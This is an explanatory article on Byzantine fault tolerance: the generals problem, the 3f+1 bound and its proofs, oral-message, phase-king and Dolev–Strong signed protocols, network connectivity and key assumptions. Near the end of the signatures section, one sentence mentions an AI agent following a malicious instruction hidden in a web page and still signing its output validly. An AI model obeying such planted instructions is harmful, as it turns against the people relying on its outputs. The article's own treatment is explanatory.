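# Byzantine Agreement and Computing with Corrupted Components

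## What is a Byzantine fault, and why is a vote not enough?

In a distributed computing system, the parts work together by exchanging messages. Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting the non-faulty parts to settle on a single value when other parts may be faulty. A faulty part may do anything, including sending nothing, sending nonsense, or sending different numbers to different neighbours. Researchers designing flight computers encountered the problem in the 1970s, and it has since become central to replicated databases and to blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by many computers whose owners don't trust one another.

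A *component* is any part that receives, computes and sends. The number of components is *n*, and *f* is the largest number of faulty ones that the design must tolerate. A component is *honest* if it follows its protocol, even if it is wrong about the world. A *Byzantine fault* can make a component behave in any way, including differently towards different observers. *Equivocation* means sending conflicting messages to different recipients, and it causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

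### Why voting needs identical inputs

The obvious way to get reliable answers from unreliable machines is to give several of them the same job and take the majority answer. With three machines, two can outvote one that fails. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes an aircraft computer that works this way. Several processors each run every step of a critical task, and a processor that needs the result reads all the copies and typically takes the value that two out of three agree on. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that they knew no other way to build a reliable computer, apart from using intrinsically reliable circuits.

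The vote works only if the sound machines all produce the same output, and that is guaranteed only if they all start from the same input. But any single input comes from a single physical source. Suppose a broken altitude sensor sends 3,000 feet to one computer, 3,400 to the second and 9,000 to the third. All three computers are working correctly, and each computes the right response to the number it received. The three responses differ, so there is no majority and the vote fails.

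Lamport and colleagues explain that processors can get different values from a faulty sensor even if they all read it from the same wire. The sensor can put a voltage on the wire that falls between the levels for 0 and 1, and some processors will read it as a 0 and others as a 1. Even when a clock is working correctly, if two processors read it just as it advances, one may get the old time and the other the new.

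Extra sensors guard against bad readings, but they don't ensure that processors agree. Lamport and colleagues use the example of a missile defence system, which should have several radars because one may deliver meaningless readings, and these are useless however carefully they are distributed. With several radars, a processor can discard the outlier. But each radar might still give different readings to different processors, so two sound processors may discard different outliers and reach different conclusions. The redundant radars help only if the processors also make sure they all use the same set of readings.

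Nor does it help to replace the vote with an average or a median. Wensley and colleagues give the example of three clocks that periodically correct themselves, each by reading all three and adopting the middle value. The usual defence of this method is that with one bad clock the median is either a good clock's value or lies between two good values. To put illustrative numbers on their counterexample, let clock A be 10 microseconds ahead of clock B, and let clock C be faulty in such a way that A reads it as 20 ahead of B while B reads it as 10 behind. A sees 20, 10 and 0, and the middle value is its own. B sees 10, 0 and −10, and the middle value is again its own. So neither good clock ever corrects itself, and the two slowly drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues add that no cleverer algorithm will save three clocks from a fault of this kind, though one for four clocks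 exists. (Without signatures, tolerating *f* Byzantine components takes at least 3*f* + 1 in all.)

The processors still have to exchange reports of what each received and compute a common value from them. But these reports also pass through components that may be faulty, and a faulty component can misreport what it received.

### Where the problem came from

According to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked SRI, a research institute, in 1973 to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aircraft. Airliners of the time already carried computers, but the crew could take over if one failed. NASA was studying fuel-saving designs with much smaller stability margins that would depend on the computer to stay safely in the air. Wensley and colleagues quote a target failure probability below one in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight.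 SRI called its machine SIFT, for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance, and the clock problem arose in its design.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, stated the general problem and settled how many processors are needed to solve it. Lamport recalls in his notes on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them. He writes that he had come upon such faults independently, but that SRI's SIFT team had formulated the problem before he arrived, and more elegantly. Shostak found the four-processor solution and the impossibility proof, Pease generalised the solution, and Lamport contributed the version with digital signatures.

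The name came two years later. Lamport thought that a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for a problem he considered important. He wrote in his notes on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that he took the generals from an older puzzle, sometimes called the Chinese Generals Problem, in which two generals must coordinate through messengers who may never arrive. He made some of his generals traitors. The generals were originally Albanian, because he thought Albania was so closed that nobody would be around to object, but he made them Byzantine after his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

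Lamport reports a 1997 email from a former Boeing employee, who said that Boeing's passenger-plane designers had known about the problem of Byzantine faults since 1986, but that those working on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it. This is one man's recollection, but it is plausible because the fault is easy to overlook in a design that votes at every step.

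### From crashes to Byzantine faults

Designers rank faults by how much they allow a faulty component to do. The mildest is the *crash*, in which the component works correctly until it stops permanently. An *omission* fault is more severe, because the component misses some messages but keeps running. Manning's *System models and order and time*, a textbook chapter on distributed systems, describes it as pausing and resuming, and lists separately the component that crashes and comes back, possibly having lost part of its memory. None of these faults makes a component send anything false, but a Byzantine fault can. Since a Byzantine component may also crash or drop messages, a system that tolerates *f* Byzantine faults also tolerates *f* of the milder ones.

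A system needs relatively few copies of a component to survive crashes. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a set of university lecture slides by Canini, gives the standard figure of 2*f* + 1 copies for *f* simultaneous crashes. If *f* copies crash, the remaining *f* + 1 are still a majority and can carry on. According to the same slides, a component with a Byzantine fault can also compute wrong results, send conflicting information to different parts of the system, and collude with other faulty components. The cause can be an ordinary software bug or hardware failure as well as an intruder, so the word "Byzantine" does not imply intent.

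Wensley and colleagues planned for a broken clock that shows each observer exactly the wrong time, though they concede that such behaviour "may seem unrealistically malicious". They did so because of the reliability target. Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing, so the designers had to prove it mathematically, and a proof can leave out a failure mode only if someone can show that the mode is sufficiently improbable. Nobody could estimate how likely a clock was to fail in this way, so the proof had to cover it. Lamport and colleagues make the same point in terms of cost. In their view, the only way to make fault tolerance cheaper is to assume something about how components fail, for example that a computer may fail to respond but never responds incorrectly. That is sensible for many systems, but the assumption may be wrong, so a designer who makes it needs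 some evidence about the components.

### Broadcast and agreement

Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a single general giving a single order. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, the commander included, may be a traitor. Two conditions must hold:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

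This is *Byzantine broadcast*. In the altitude example, the sensor is the commander and the three computers are the lieutenants. The first condition makes the computers use the same number, and the second makes them use the right one when the sensor works. When the sensor is broken, they can use any number, as long as it is the same one.

In *Byzantine agreement* there is no commander. Every component starts with a value of its own, and again there are two conditions:

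- All honest components decide the same value.
- If all honest components started with the same value, they decide that value.

The early literature uses these names loosely. Dolev and colleagues (1982) give "Byzantine Agreement", "unanimity" and "interactive consistency" as names from different papers for the kind of agreement they study, which they describe as a guaranteed way of sending out one value. This report calls that broadcast. In the 1980 paper, "interactive consistency" means more specifically that every honest component ends up with the same list of everyone's values, and that the entry for each honest component is correct.

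When most components are honest, a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other. The Decentralized Thoughts blog post *Broadcast from agreement and agreement from broadcast* (2020) gives the constructions. To get agreement from broadcast, each of the *n* components broadcasts its starting value. Every honest component then has the same list of *n* values and picks the majority value, or a fixed default if there is none. They all pick the same value because their lists are identical, so the first condition holds. If the honest components all started with *v*, then *v* fills more than half of the list, because *f* < *n*/2, so the second condition holds as well.

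In the other direction, the sender first sends its value to everyone, and each component then uses what it received (or a default, if nothing came) as its input to the agreement protocol. If the sender is honest, all honest components start with its value and must decide it. If the sender sends different values to different components, the protocol still brings the honest ones to a common value.

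Agreement is not well defined without an honest majority. Suppose ten components all behave correctly, and five start with 1 and five with 0. The five that start with 1 cannot rule out that they are the only honest components and that the other five are faulty but behaving correctly. In that case, the second condition requires them to decide 1. By the same reasoning, the other five must decide 0. But all ten may be honest, and then the first condition fails.

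Now suppose that there are five components and that the three honest ones start with 1, 1 and 0. If the two faulty ones both claim 0, they can tip the result to 0, against the honest majority, without violating either condition. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That is fair when the generals are choosing between plans, but less reassuring when the question has a correct answer, because agreement guarantees only that the honest components give the same answer, not that the answer is true.

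### Timing, adversaries and replication

Whether a protocol works depends heavily on what its designer assumes about message delays. In a *synchronous* system, delay has a known limit, as it might between processors wired together inside one aircraft. A receiver can therefore detect a missing message. Let μ be the longest time it can take to produce and deliver a message, and τ the largest difference between two honest clocks. Lamport and colleagues point out that a message due to start at time *T* on the sender's clock must arrive by *T* + μ + τ on the receiver's. If μ is 10 milliseconds and τ is 1, a receiver that has heard nothing by *T* + 11 milliseconds can treat the message as never sent.

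In an *asynchronous* system, message delay has no limit. An example is a group of servers on the open internet facing an attacker who can hold up any message for as long as he likes. A slow honest component looks exactly like a dead one. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) notes that protocols for this model cannot rely on fixed time-outs, so they run at the network's actual speed but tend to be more complex and harder to reason about. A *partially synchronous* system has a limit on delay that holds only from some unknown time on. An example is a data-centre network that normally delivers within milliseconds but is in the middle of an outage of unknown length. Manning's chapter puts real systems in this category, since they are synchronous most of the time but occasionally not.

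The timing assumption affects two kinds of guarantee differently. *Safety* means that nothing wrong is ever decided. For example, two copies of a bank's ledger never show different balances for the same account. *Liveness* means that something is eventually decided, so a customer's transfer does go through. Either is easy to guarantee without the other, since a ledger that never records anything is safe and one that accepts whatever arrives first is live. A designer may have to choose which guarantee the system keeps during a network outage.

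Researchers usually imagine a single adversary who controls and coordinates all the faulty components. A *static* adversary picks them before the protocol starts, like an intruder who planted malware on three particular servers last month. An *adaptive* adversary can pick them while the protocol is running, for instance by breaking into whichever server becomes the leader. The distinction matters most for protocols that hand the work to a small committee, because an adaptive adversary can wait to learn who the members are and then corrupt them.

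So far the components have agreed on one value, but a working service has to agree on a long series of them. The standard method is *state machine replication*, in which several components, called *replicas*, run the same deterministic program and process the same inputs in the same order. Order can change the result. If an account is empty and requests arrive to deposit 100 and withdraw 80, a replica that handles the deposit first ends with a balance of 20, while one that handles the withdrawal first refuses it and ends with 100. The replicas therefore run an agreement protocol for each place in the queue. The honest replicas then stay identical, and a simple majority vote on the outputs is sound again, provided the program is deterministic.

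A component can be any size under these definitions. Lamport and colleagues applied them to single chips and to whole missile-defence computing sites, and remarked that the two cases differ only in the size of the replicated processor. In an AI system, a component could be a chip, a worker machine in a training run, one running copy of a model, or an agent that acts on messages from other agents.

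## Why does it take 3f + 1 components to tolerate f faulty ones?

The 3*f* + 1 bound applies when components exchange ordinary, unsigned messages, which Lamport and colleagues call *oral* because the sender controls everything in them. A general can tell his neighbour what order he received, but he can't prove it. Under this bound, a system needs four components to tolerate one fault, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

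### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Say the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and each lieutenant truthfully reports his order to the other. Lieutenant 1 has again heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He can't tell this situation from the earlier one, so he must attack here too. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

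Lieutenant 1 knows that somebody is lying, but this doesn't help him. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, considers a receiver who declares the sender faulty when reports conflict. If the sender was loyal and the receiver's colleague lied, the receiver has discarded a valid order.

### A proof that covers every protocol

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of this argument, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The argument lets the lieutenants exchange messages only once, and they might be able to expose the traitor by questioning each other at length. A proper proof has to rule out every protocol, however many rounds it takes.

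Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) gave a short impossibility proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*. It is easiest to follow for Byzantine agreement, where each component starts with its own value. The impossibility also applies to the generals' case, because with two honest components out of three, any broadcast protocol could be turned into an agreement protocol.

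Suppose that three programs, A, B and C, could reach agreement with any one of them faulty. Make a second copy of each and connect all six in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. Every copy still has two neighbours running the other two programs, so it has no way to detect that it is in a ring and not a triangle. Start A, B and C with the value 0, and A′, B′ and C′ with 1. All six follow their programs correctly. Now look at three neighbouring pairs:

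- B and C both start with 0. They receive exactly the messages they would get in a triangle where A is faulty, behaving like A towards B and like A′ towards C. Two honest components that both start with 0 must decide 0.
- A′ and B′ both start with 1. They receive what they would get in a triangle where C is faulty, behaving like C towards A′ and like C′ towards B′. They must decide 1.
- C starts with 0 and A′ with 1. They receive what they would get in a triangle where B is faulty, behaving like B towards C and like B′ towards A′. They must decide the same value.

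But C has decided 0 and A′ has decided 1, so no such programs exist. A faulty component could behave as each case requires by running the other four copies in the ring and sending the resulting messages. The proof places no limit on the number of rounds or the length of the messages, and it holds even if every message arrives on time.

Lamport and colleagues use a simulation to extend the result for three components to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a protocol that tolerated two traitors. Three computers could then each run the programs of two generals, giving both its own starting value. One faulty computer would corrupt only two generals, which the protocol tolerates. The other four generals would agree, and each sound computer could adopt the decision of its own pair. Three computers would then have tolerated one fault, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any protocol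 that tolerates *f* faults with between three and 3*f* components, because that many components can always be divided into three groups of at most *f*.

### The oral-message algorithm

Four generals can tolerate one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any *f* when there are at least 3*f* + 1 generals. They assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. To meet the second condition, engineers would connect the processors by fixed lines, because the nodes of a switching network might also be faulty. A broken line between two processors looks the same as a fault in one of them, so *f* has to count broken lines as well as faulty processors.

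The algorithm is called OM(*m*), for "oral message", and it is recursive. In OM(0), the commander sends his value to every lieutenant, and each uses what he receives. For *m* above 0, OM(*m*) has three steps:

1. The commander sends his value to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant sends the value he received to all the other lieutenants. He does this by acting as the commander in OM(*m* − 1), with the original commander left out.
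3. Each lieutenant now has the value he received himself and a value for each of his colleagues. He uses the majority value.

A missing message counts as "retreat", and so does the lack of a majority. To tolerate *f* traitors, the generals run OM(*f*).

In a group of four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. The commander sends "attack" to all three lieutenants. Lieutenants 1 and 2 relay the order faithfully, but Lieutenant 3 tells them both "retreat". Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hear "attack" from the commander and from the other, and "retreat" only from Lieutenant 3, so both follow the majority and attack. With only three generals, a loyal lieutenant would have one report of "attack" and one of "retreat", with no majority to follow.

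If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. Suppose he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. The lieutenants relay what they received to each other, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all three attack. Whatever the commander sends, the lieutenants get the same three values and apply the same rule to them.

With two traitors, relaying once is not enough. Suppose the traitors among seven generals are the commander and Lieutenant 6. The commander orders Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 to attack and Lieutenants 4 and 5 to retreat. After one exchange, every loyal lieutenant has three reports of "attack" and two of "retreat", plus whatever Lieutenant 6 told him. Lieutenant 6 says "attack" to some, who see a 4–2 majority and attack. He says "retreat" to the others, who see a 3–3 tie and retreat by default. OM(2) prevents this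 because the lieutenants also compare what Lieutenant 6 told each of them. All five who compare are loyal, so they agree on one version of his report.

The proof that OM(*f*) always works is by induction, with separate cases for a loyal commander and a traitorous one. If the commander is a traitor, at most *f* − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. There are at least 3*f* lieutenants, which is more than 3(*f* − 1), so OM(*f* − 1) works among them by the induction hypothesis. Every loyal lieutenant therefore gets the same list of reports and computes the same majority.

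That reasoning fails if the commander is loyal, because all *f* traitors may be lieutenants, and OM(*f* − 1) does not guarantee agreement against that many. Lamport and colleagues therefore prove a separate lemma, that OM(*m*) delivers a loyal commander's order to every loyal lieutenant if there are at most *k* traitors and more than 2*k* + *m* generals. This is obvious for OM(0). At each higher level, the loyal lieutenants all receive the right value and relay it through OM(*m* − 1). The number of generals and the level have both dropped by one, so the condition still holds and the values they relay arrive correctly. The loyal lieutenants also outnumber the traitors, so the right value wins the majority. Setting *k* and *m* equal to *f* gives more than 3*f* generals.

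### Cutting the number of messages

OM(*f*) works with the minimum number of generals, 3*f* + 1, but it sends many messages. With seven generals and two traitors, the commander sends 6 messages. Each of the six lieutenants relays his order to the five others, which takes 30 messages. The recipient of each of those 30 messages then relays it to the remaining four lieutenants, which takes another 120, for a total of 156. With ten generals and three traitors, the total is 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609.

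Lamport and colleagues thought some messages could be combined, but expected any solution to need many messages. In 1982, Dolev and Strong published the first algorithms whose message count is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A simpler polynomial protocol is *phase king*, due to Berman, Garay and Perry. Abraham and Lewis-Pye (2022), in *Phase-King through the lens of Gradecast*, present a version for agreement among 3*f* + 1 components. It runs in *f* + 1 phases, each with a different component as "king", and each phase has three rounds:

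1. Every component sends its current value to all the others.
2. A component that received the same value from at least *n* − *f* components (counting itself) sends that value to everyone. At the end of this round, a component that has *n* − *f* copies of a value adopts it and is *sure* of it. A component with fewer copies, but at least *f* + 1, adopts the value without being sure. Any other component keeps its old value.
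3. The king sends its value to everyone, and each component that is not sure adopts it.

The protocol works because any two groups of *n* − *f* components share at least *n* − 2*f* members. When *n* = 3*f* + 1, they share at least *f* + 1, so at least one shared member is honest. An honest component sends everyone the same value in the first round, so two honest components cannot send different values in the second round.

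Suppose an honest component is sure of a value. It has *n* − *f* copies, and at least *f* + 1 of them came from honest components, which sent the same value to everybody. So every honest component has at least *f* + 1 copies and adopts that value, including the king if it is honest. No other value can reach *f* + 1 copies, because only the *f* faulty components would send one. An honest king therefore never contradicts a component that is sure, and all the honest components hold the same value after its phase. At least one of the *f* + 1 kings is honest, and in every phase after that king's, the honest components are all sure of the value and ignore any dishonest king.

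The table compares the largest number of messages each protocol sends if every component sends whenever it can. The phase-king figures include an initial *n* − 1 messages from a commander, so that both protocols solve the broadcast problem.

| Components | Faults tolerated | OM(*f*) | Phase king |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| 7 | 2 | 156 | 276 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,609 | 765 |
| 13 | 4 | 108,384 | 1,632 |

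The phase-king count grows roughly as *n*³ when *f* is close to a third of *n*. *A Recursive Early-Stopping Phase King Protocol* describes a recursive version that avoids most of this. It replaces the long series of single kings with two groups, each with about half the components, and each group runs the protocol internally to choose the king's value. If fewer than a third of all the components are faulty, then fewer than a third are faulty in at least one of the groups. *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) gives the total for the recursive version as on the order of *n*² bits.

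But phase king takes 3(*f* + 1) rounds, whereas OM(*f*) takes *f* + 1, which is the minimum. Abraham and Dolev (2015), in *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity*, recount how hard it was to find an algorithm that needs both few rounds and few messages. Berman and Garay found one that needs more than 4*f* components. Garay and Moses (1998), in *Fully Polynomial Byzantine Agreement for N-Greater-Than-3T Processors in T+1 Rounds*, later found one that needs only 3*f* + 1.

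### When components are not all connected

These protocols let every component send messages directly to every other. In many networks messages have to pass through intermediate components, and a faulty one can alter or block them.

In 1982, Lamport and colleagues extended their algorithm to networks they call 3*m*-regular, where *m* is the number of traitors. Every general in such a network has 3*m* neighbours with separate routes to any given general other than himself. These routes share no intermediaries and do not pass through him. Dolev proved that a weaker condition is enough. Agreement is possible exactly when *n* is at least 3*f* + 1 and the network has *connectivity* of at least 2*f* + 1, which means that removing 2*f* or fewer components cannot split it. For ten faults, the 1982 condition requires each component to have at least 30 neighbours, while Dolev's allows as few as 21.

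The figure of 2*f* + 1 comes from a majority vote. By Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, a network with connectivity 2*f* + 1 has at least that many routes between any two components, with no intermediary on more than one route. The sender sends a copy of its message along each route. The faulty components can spoil at most *f* copies, so at least *f* + 1 arrive intact and outnumber the rest. Any two nonfaulty components can therefore communicate as reliably as if they had a direct line, and they can run an ordinary agreement protocol. This method is slower and uses more bandwidth. According to the textbook chapter *Consensus*, simulating direct lines this way can multiply the number of rounds by as much as *n*.

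Dolev uses four components connected in a square to show why less connectivity isn't enough. X and Y are at opposite corners, with U and W at the corners between them. If U reports to X that Y sent 0 while W reports that Y sent 1, X can't tell which report is false. Y has the same problem with messages from X. Dolev notes that even knowing that the faulty component is either U or W wouldn't help them. So these four components can't tolerate a single fault, although four with a direct line between every pair can. Larger networks with too little connectivity reduce to this case, with groups of up to *f* components in place of U and W.

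### Settling for approximate agreement

Lamport and colleagues show that the bound still holds when the generals only have to act at about the same time, rather than agree exactly. In their example, a commander sends an attack time. All loyal lieutenants must attack within 10 minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within 10 minutes of the time he ordered.

If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could use the method to agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other lieutenant and copies his decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too.

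If the commander is loyal, any loyal lieutenant has a time within 10 minutes of 1:00 or 2:00 and immediately makes the right choice. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most 10 minutes apart. One can't have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later, so they never choose opposite orders at the first step. If only one has decided, the other copies him, and if neither has, they both retreat. This would solve the original problem with three generals, which is impossible. As before, the simulation argument extends this impossibility to 3*f* generals. Averaging algorithms therefore face the same limit if they must meet both conditions.

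The condition about loyal commanders is essential here. *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem*, which Lamport first issued as a technical report in 1980, relaxes it so that the commander's value is binding only when no component is faulty. Approximate agreement on numbers in a bounded range then becomes possible with any number of faults. But a single faulty component would release the others from following a loyal commander, so the guarantee is of little use for distributing a sensor reading.

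### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if components cannot attach unforgeable signatures to their messages. In the ring proof, the faulty A has to imitate a neighbour of B′ and C′, which started with 1, while the real B and C started with 0. Signatures would prevent this, because A would need messages signed by B and C that they never sent. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can tolerate one traitor if they sign their messages.

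According to *Fast Byzantine Agreement* (2013), the impossibility holds unless components have signatures they can pass on or some other way to prevent equivocation. *Consensus* gives the simplest example of another way. If a faulty component can lie but has to send the same message to everyone, the honest ones can all broadcast their opinions and take the majority, which works whenever fewer than half are faulty. As with the faulty sensor, an ordinary shared wire is not enough to ensure that everyone gets the same message.

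More generally, the proofs assume that a component can check a claim only by asking others. Lieutenant 1 can't tell who is lying because he can't see the order Lieutenant 2 received. But some answers are easy to check directly. If several machines are asked for the prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply the proposed factors and test whether they are prime, so one correct answer is enough even if every other machine is faulty. When people report that a system tolerates faults in more than a third of its components, as some do for groups of language-model agents, either one of these assumptions doesn't hold, the task is easier than Byzantine agreement, or the faults aren't the worst possible.

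## What do digital signatures change?

A digital signature lets a lieutenant prove what order he received. It is a short piece of data that a component computes from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message undetected, and that every general can check every signature. They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures, so traitors may sign for one another.

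### Three generals with signed orders

Suppose the commander is a traitor who signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. Each lieutenant forwards his signed order to the other, so both have the same two orders. They apply the same rule, such as retreating if the orders conflict, so they take the same action. They also know that the commander is the traitor, because nobody could have forged a loyal commander's signature.

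Now suppose the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. Lieutenant 2 can't forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat, so he can only forward the real order or keep quiet. Lieutenant 1 therefore sees only "attack" and obeys it. Unlike with oral messages, Lieutenant 1 can tell the two situations apart.

Anyone with the commander's public key can check the signatures on the two conflicting orders, so the orders are also evidence against him later. Other misbehaviour is harder to prove. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine* finds that when message delays have no known limit, sending a message that the sender could not have produced from what it had received is harder to detect than equivocation (sending conflicting messages).

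### The Dolev–Strong protocol

Forwarding each order once isn't enough if the commander can choose when to send it. Decentralized Thoughts' *Dolev-Strong* (2019) describes how a two-round version fails. The commander sends nothing in round 1, then sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone in round 2. Lieutenant 1 accepts it but has no round left to forward it, so Lieutenant 2 receives no order and retreats by default.

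Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, prevent this by requiring more signatures as time passes. A value that arrives in round *r* counts only if *r* different components have signed it, beginning with the original sender. The late "attack" has one signature in round 2, so Lieutenant 1 rejects it. The full protocol, usually cited from the 1983 journal version, takes *f* + 1 rounds:

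1. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. A component that accepts a new value in round *r* adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone else in round *r* + 1. It does this for the first two values it accepts and ignores any others.
3. After round *f* + 1, a component that has accepted exactly one value decides on it. A component that has accepted none, or two, decides on a fixed default.

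With signatures, the loyal generals in a group of four can agree even if the other two are traitors. Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 3 are the traitors, and the commander orders Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack. The traitors also both sign an order to retreat. If Lieutenant 3 shows it to Lieutenant 1 in round 2, Lieutenant 1 accepts it, signs it and sends it to Lieutenant 2 in round 3. Both then hold two orders and choose the default. If Lieutenant 3 waits until round 3, the order needs a third signature, which could only come from a loyal lieutenant, who would also have sent the order to the other loyal lieutenant.

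The general proof is equally short. An honest sender signs only one value, which reaches everyone in round 1, and nobody can forge another. If the sender is faulty, it is enough to show that any value one honest component accepts reaches all the others. There are two cases:

- The component accepts the value before the last round. It adds its signature and forwards the value, which arrives in the next round with enough signatures for everyone to accept.
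- The component accepts the value in round *f* + 1. The value then has *f* + 1 signatures, and at most *f* of them belong to faulty components. At least one honest component signed it earlier and sent it to everyone.

Ignoring a third value does no harm, because every honest component will have received at least two and will choose the default.

Lamport and colleagues had already published a similar algorithm with essentially the same proof, but in theirs a lieutenant forwards every new order the commander signs. The limit of two orders per lieutenant keeps the number of messages to the order of *n*². With ten generals and three traitors, the protocol needs at most 153 messages if nobody writes back to the commander, compared with 765 for phase king, though each message may carry several signatures.

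Decentralized Thoughts remarks that the 1982 description of the earlier algorithm has no explicit rule for rejecting signature chains that arrive late. Lamport and colleagues do give deadlines in their later discussion of time-outs, and the deadlines grow with the number of signatures. If a component waits 11 milliseconds for an order with one signature, it waits 22 for two and 33 for three.

Signatures also reduce the number of connections a network needs. Intermediate components can block a signed message but can't change it, so one route through honest components is enough. Lamport and colleagues show that broadcast works whenever the honest components form a connected network, although it takes extra rounds if the routes are long. To guarantee this against ten faults, a network needs connectivity of 11, compared with 21 without signatures. A broken line only removes a route and no longer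 has to count as a faulty component.

### Broadcast, agreement and outside clients

Dolev–Strong broadcast tolerates any number of faulty components. For example, if three of five replicas are faulty and any one of the five broadcasts a value, the two honest replicas will settle on the same result. This doesn't mean that a system can do everything with a dishonest majority.

Even with signatures, agreement requires an honest majority. *Sublinear Message Bounds of Authenticated Implicit Byzantine Agreement* (Kumar and Molla, 2023) gives the limits as *f* < *n* for signed broadcast and *f* < *n*/2 for signed agreement. If two honest replicas start with 1 and three faulty ones all sign 0, no replica has equivocated and every signature is valid, so the signatures don't reveal which replicas are faulty.

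An outside client has a similar problem when it asks the replicas for a result. If at most *f* replicas are faulty, the client can trust *f* + 1 matching replies, because at least one came from a correct replica. To guarantee that many correct replies when *f* replicas send wrong replies or none, the system needs 2*f* + 1 replicas. With three faulty replicas out of five, the client may receive three signed copies of a wrong answer and two of the right one.

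The honest replicas can't convince the client with their signature chains. Whether a chain counted depended on when it arrived, and Decentralized Thoughts points out that a replica can't prove the arrival time to a client who was offline. The three faulty replicas could later sign a different order among themselves and claim that it arrived in round 3. A client who had stayed online and enforced the deadlines itself would not be fooled.

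### Keys, clocks and honest mistakes

To use signatures, every component must have the others' correct public keys before the protocol starts. Garay, Katz and colleagues (2007), in *Round Complexity of Authenticated Broadcast with a Dishonest Majority*, note that broadcast with a third or more of the components corrupt requires additional setup. It isn't enough for the components to announce their own keys, because a faulty one could announce different keys to different neighbours, who would then disagree about what it had signed. Blockchains sometimes have long-term keys for a stable group of participants but not for everyone, and Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting*, study agreement in such cases.

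The keys must also stay secret. In *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, Gordon, Katz and colleagues (2009) consider an attacker who fully controls *a* components and has stolen the signing keys of *c* others that still follow the protocol. They prove that, for any fixed *a* and any fixed *c* above zero, broadcast is possible exactly when 2*a* + min(*a*, *c*) < *n*. With ten components, a single stolen key reduces the number of faulty components the system can tolerate to four. A second reduces it to three, the same as without signatures. These limits apply if the components with stolen keys must still decide the same value as the other honest components. A designer who counts them as faulty can keep the original protocol, but it no longer guarantees them anything.

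A faulty component can also replay an old signed order when the commander next sends one, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the orders. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* shows that no signed protocol that tolerates a third or more corrupt components stays secure when even two copies run in parallel with only a shared set of keys as setup. If everyone already agrees on a number for each run, signatures from one run can't count in another.

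The signatures' required strength depends on the expected faults. For accidental malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest signing a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by *P*, a power of two. If *P* is 2³², a malfunctioning processor has about a one-in-four-billion chance of producing a valid signature by luck. An attacker could calculate the secret number from the number that others use to check the signature, so a system that may be attacked needs proper cryptography.

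Dolev–Strong also needs a known limit on message delay. If an honest component's message takes longer than the limit, the recipient will reject it, and honest components may then reach different decisions. A generous limit makes this less likely but slows every round. Under partial synchrony, agreement requires 3*f* + 1 components even with signatures.

Even when all these assumptions hold, a signature shows only who sent a message. A broken altitude sensor can put a valid signature on a false reading. An AI agent that has followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page will still sign its output with the same valid key.

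### Hardware that prevents equivocation

Designers who can't rely on known delays can instead give each replica a small trusted device that stops it from equivocating. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) describes two of the best-known designs. Attested append-only memory (A2M) keeps a log whose existing entries nobody can change, and certifies the position of each entry. TrInc replaces the log with a counter that gives each message a number and never reuses one.

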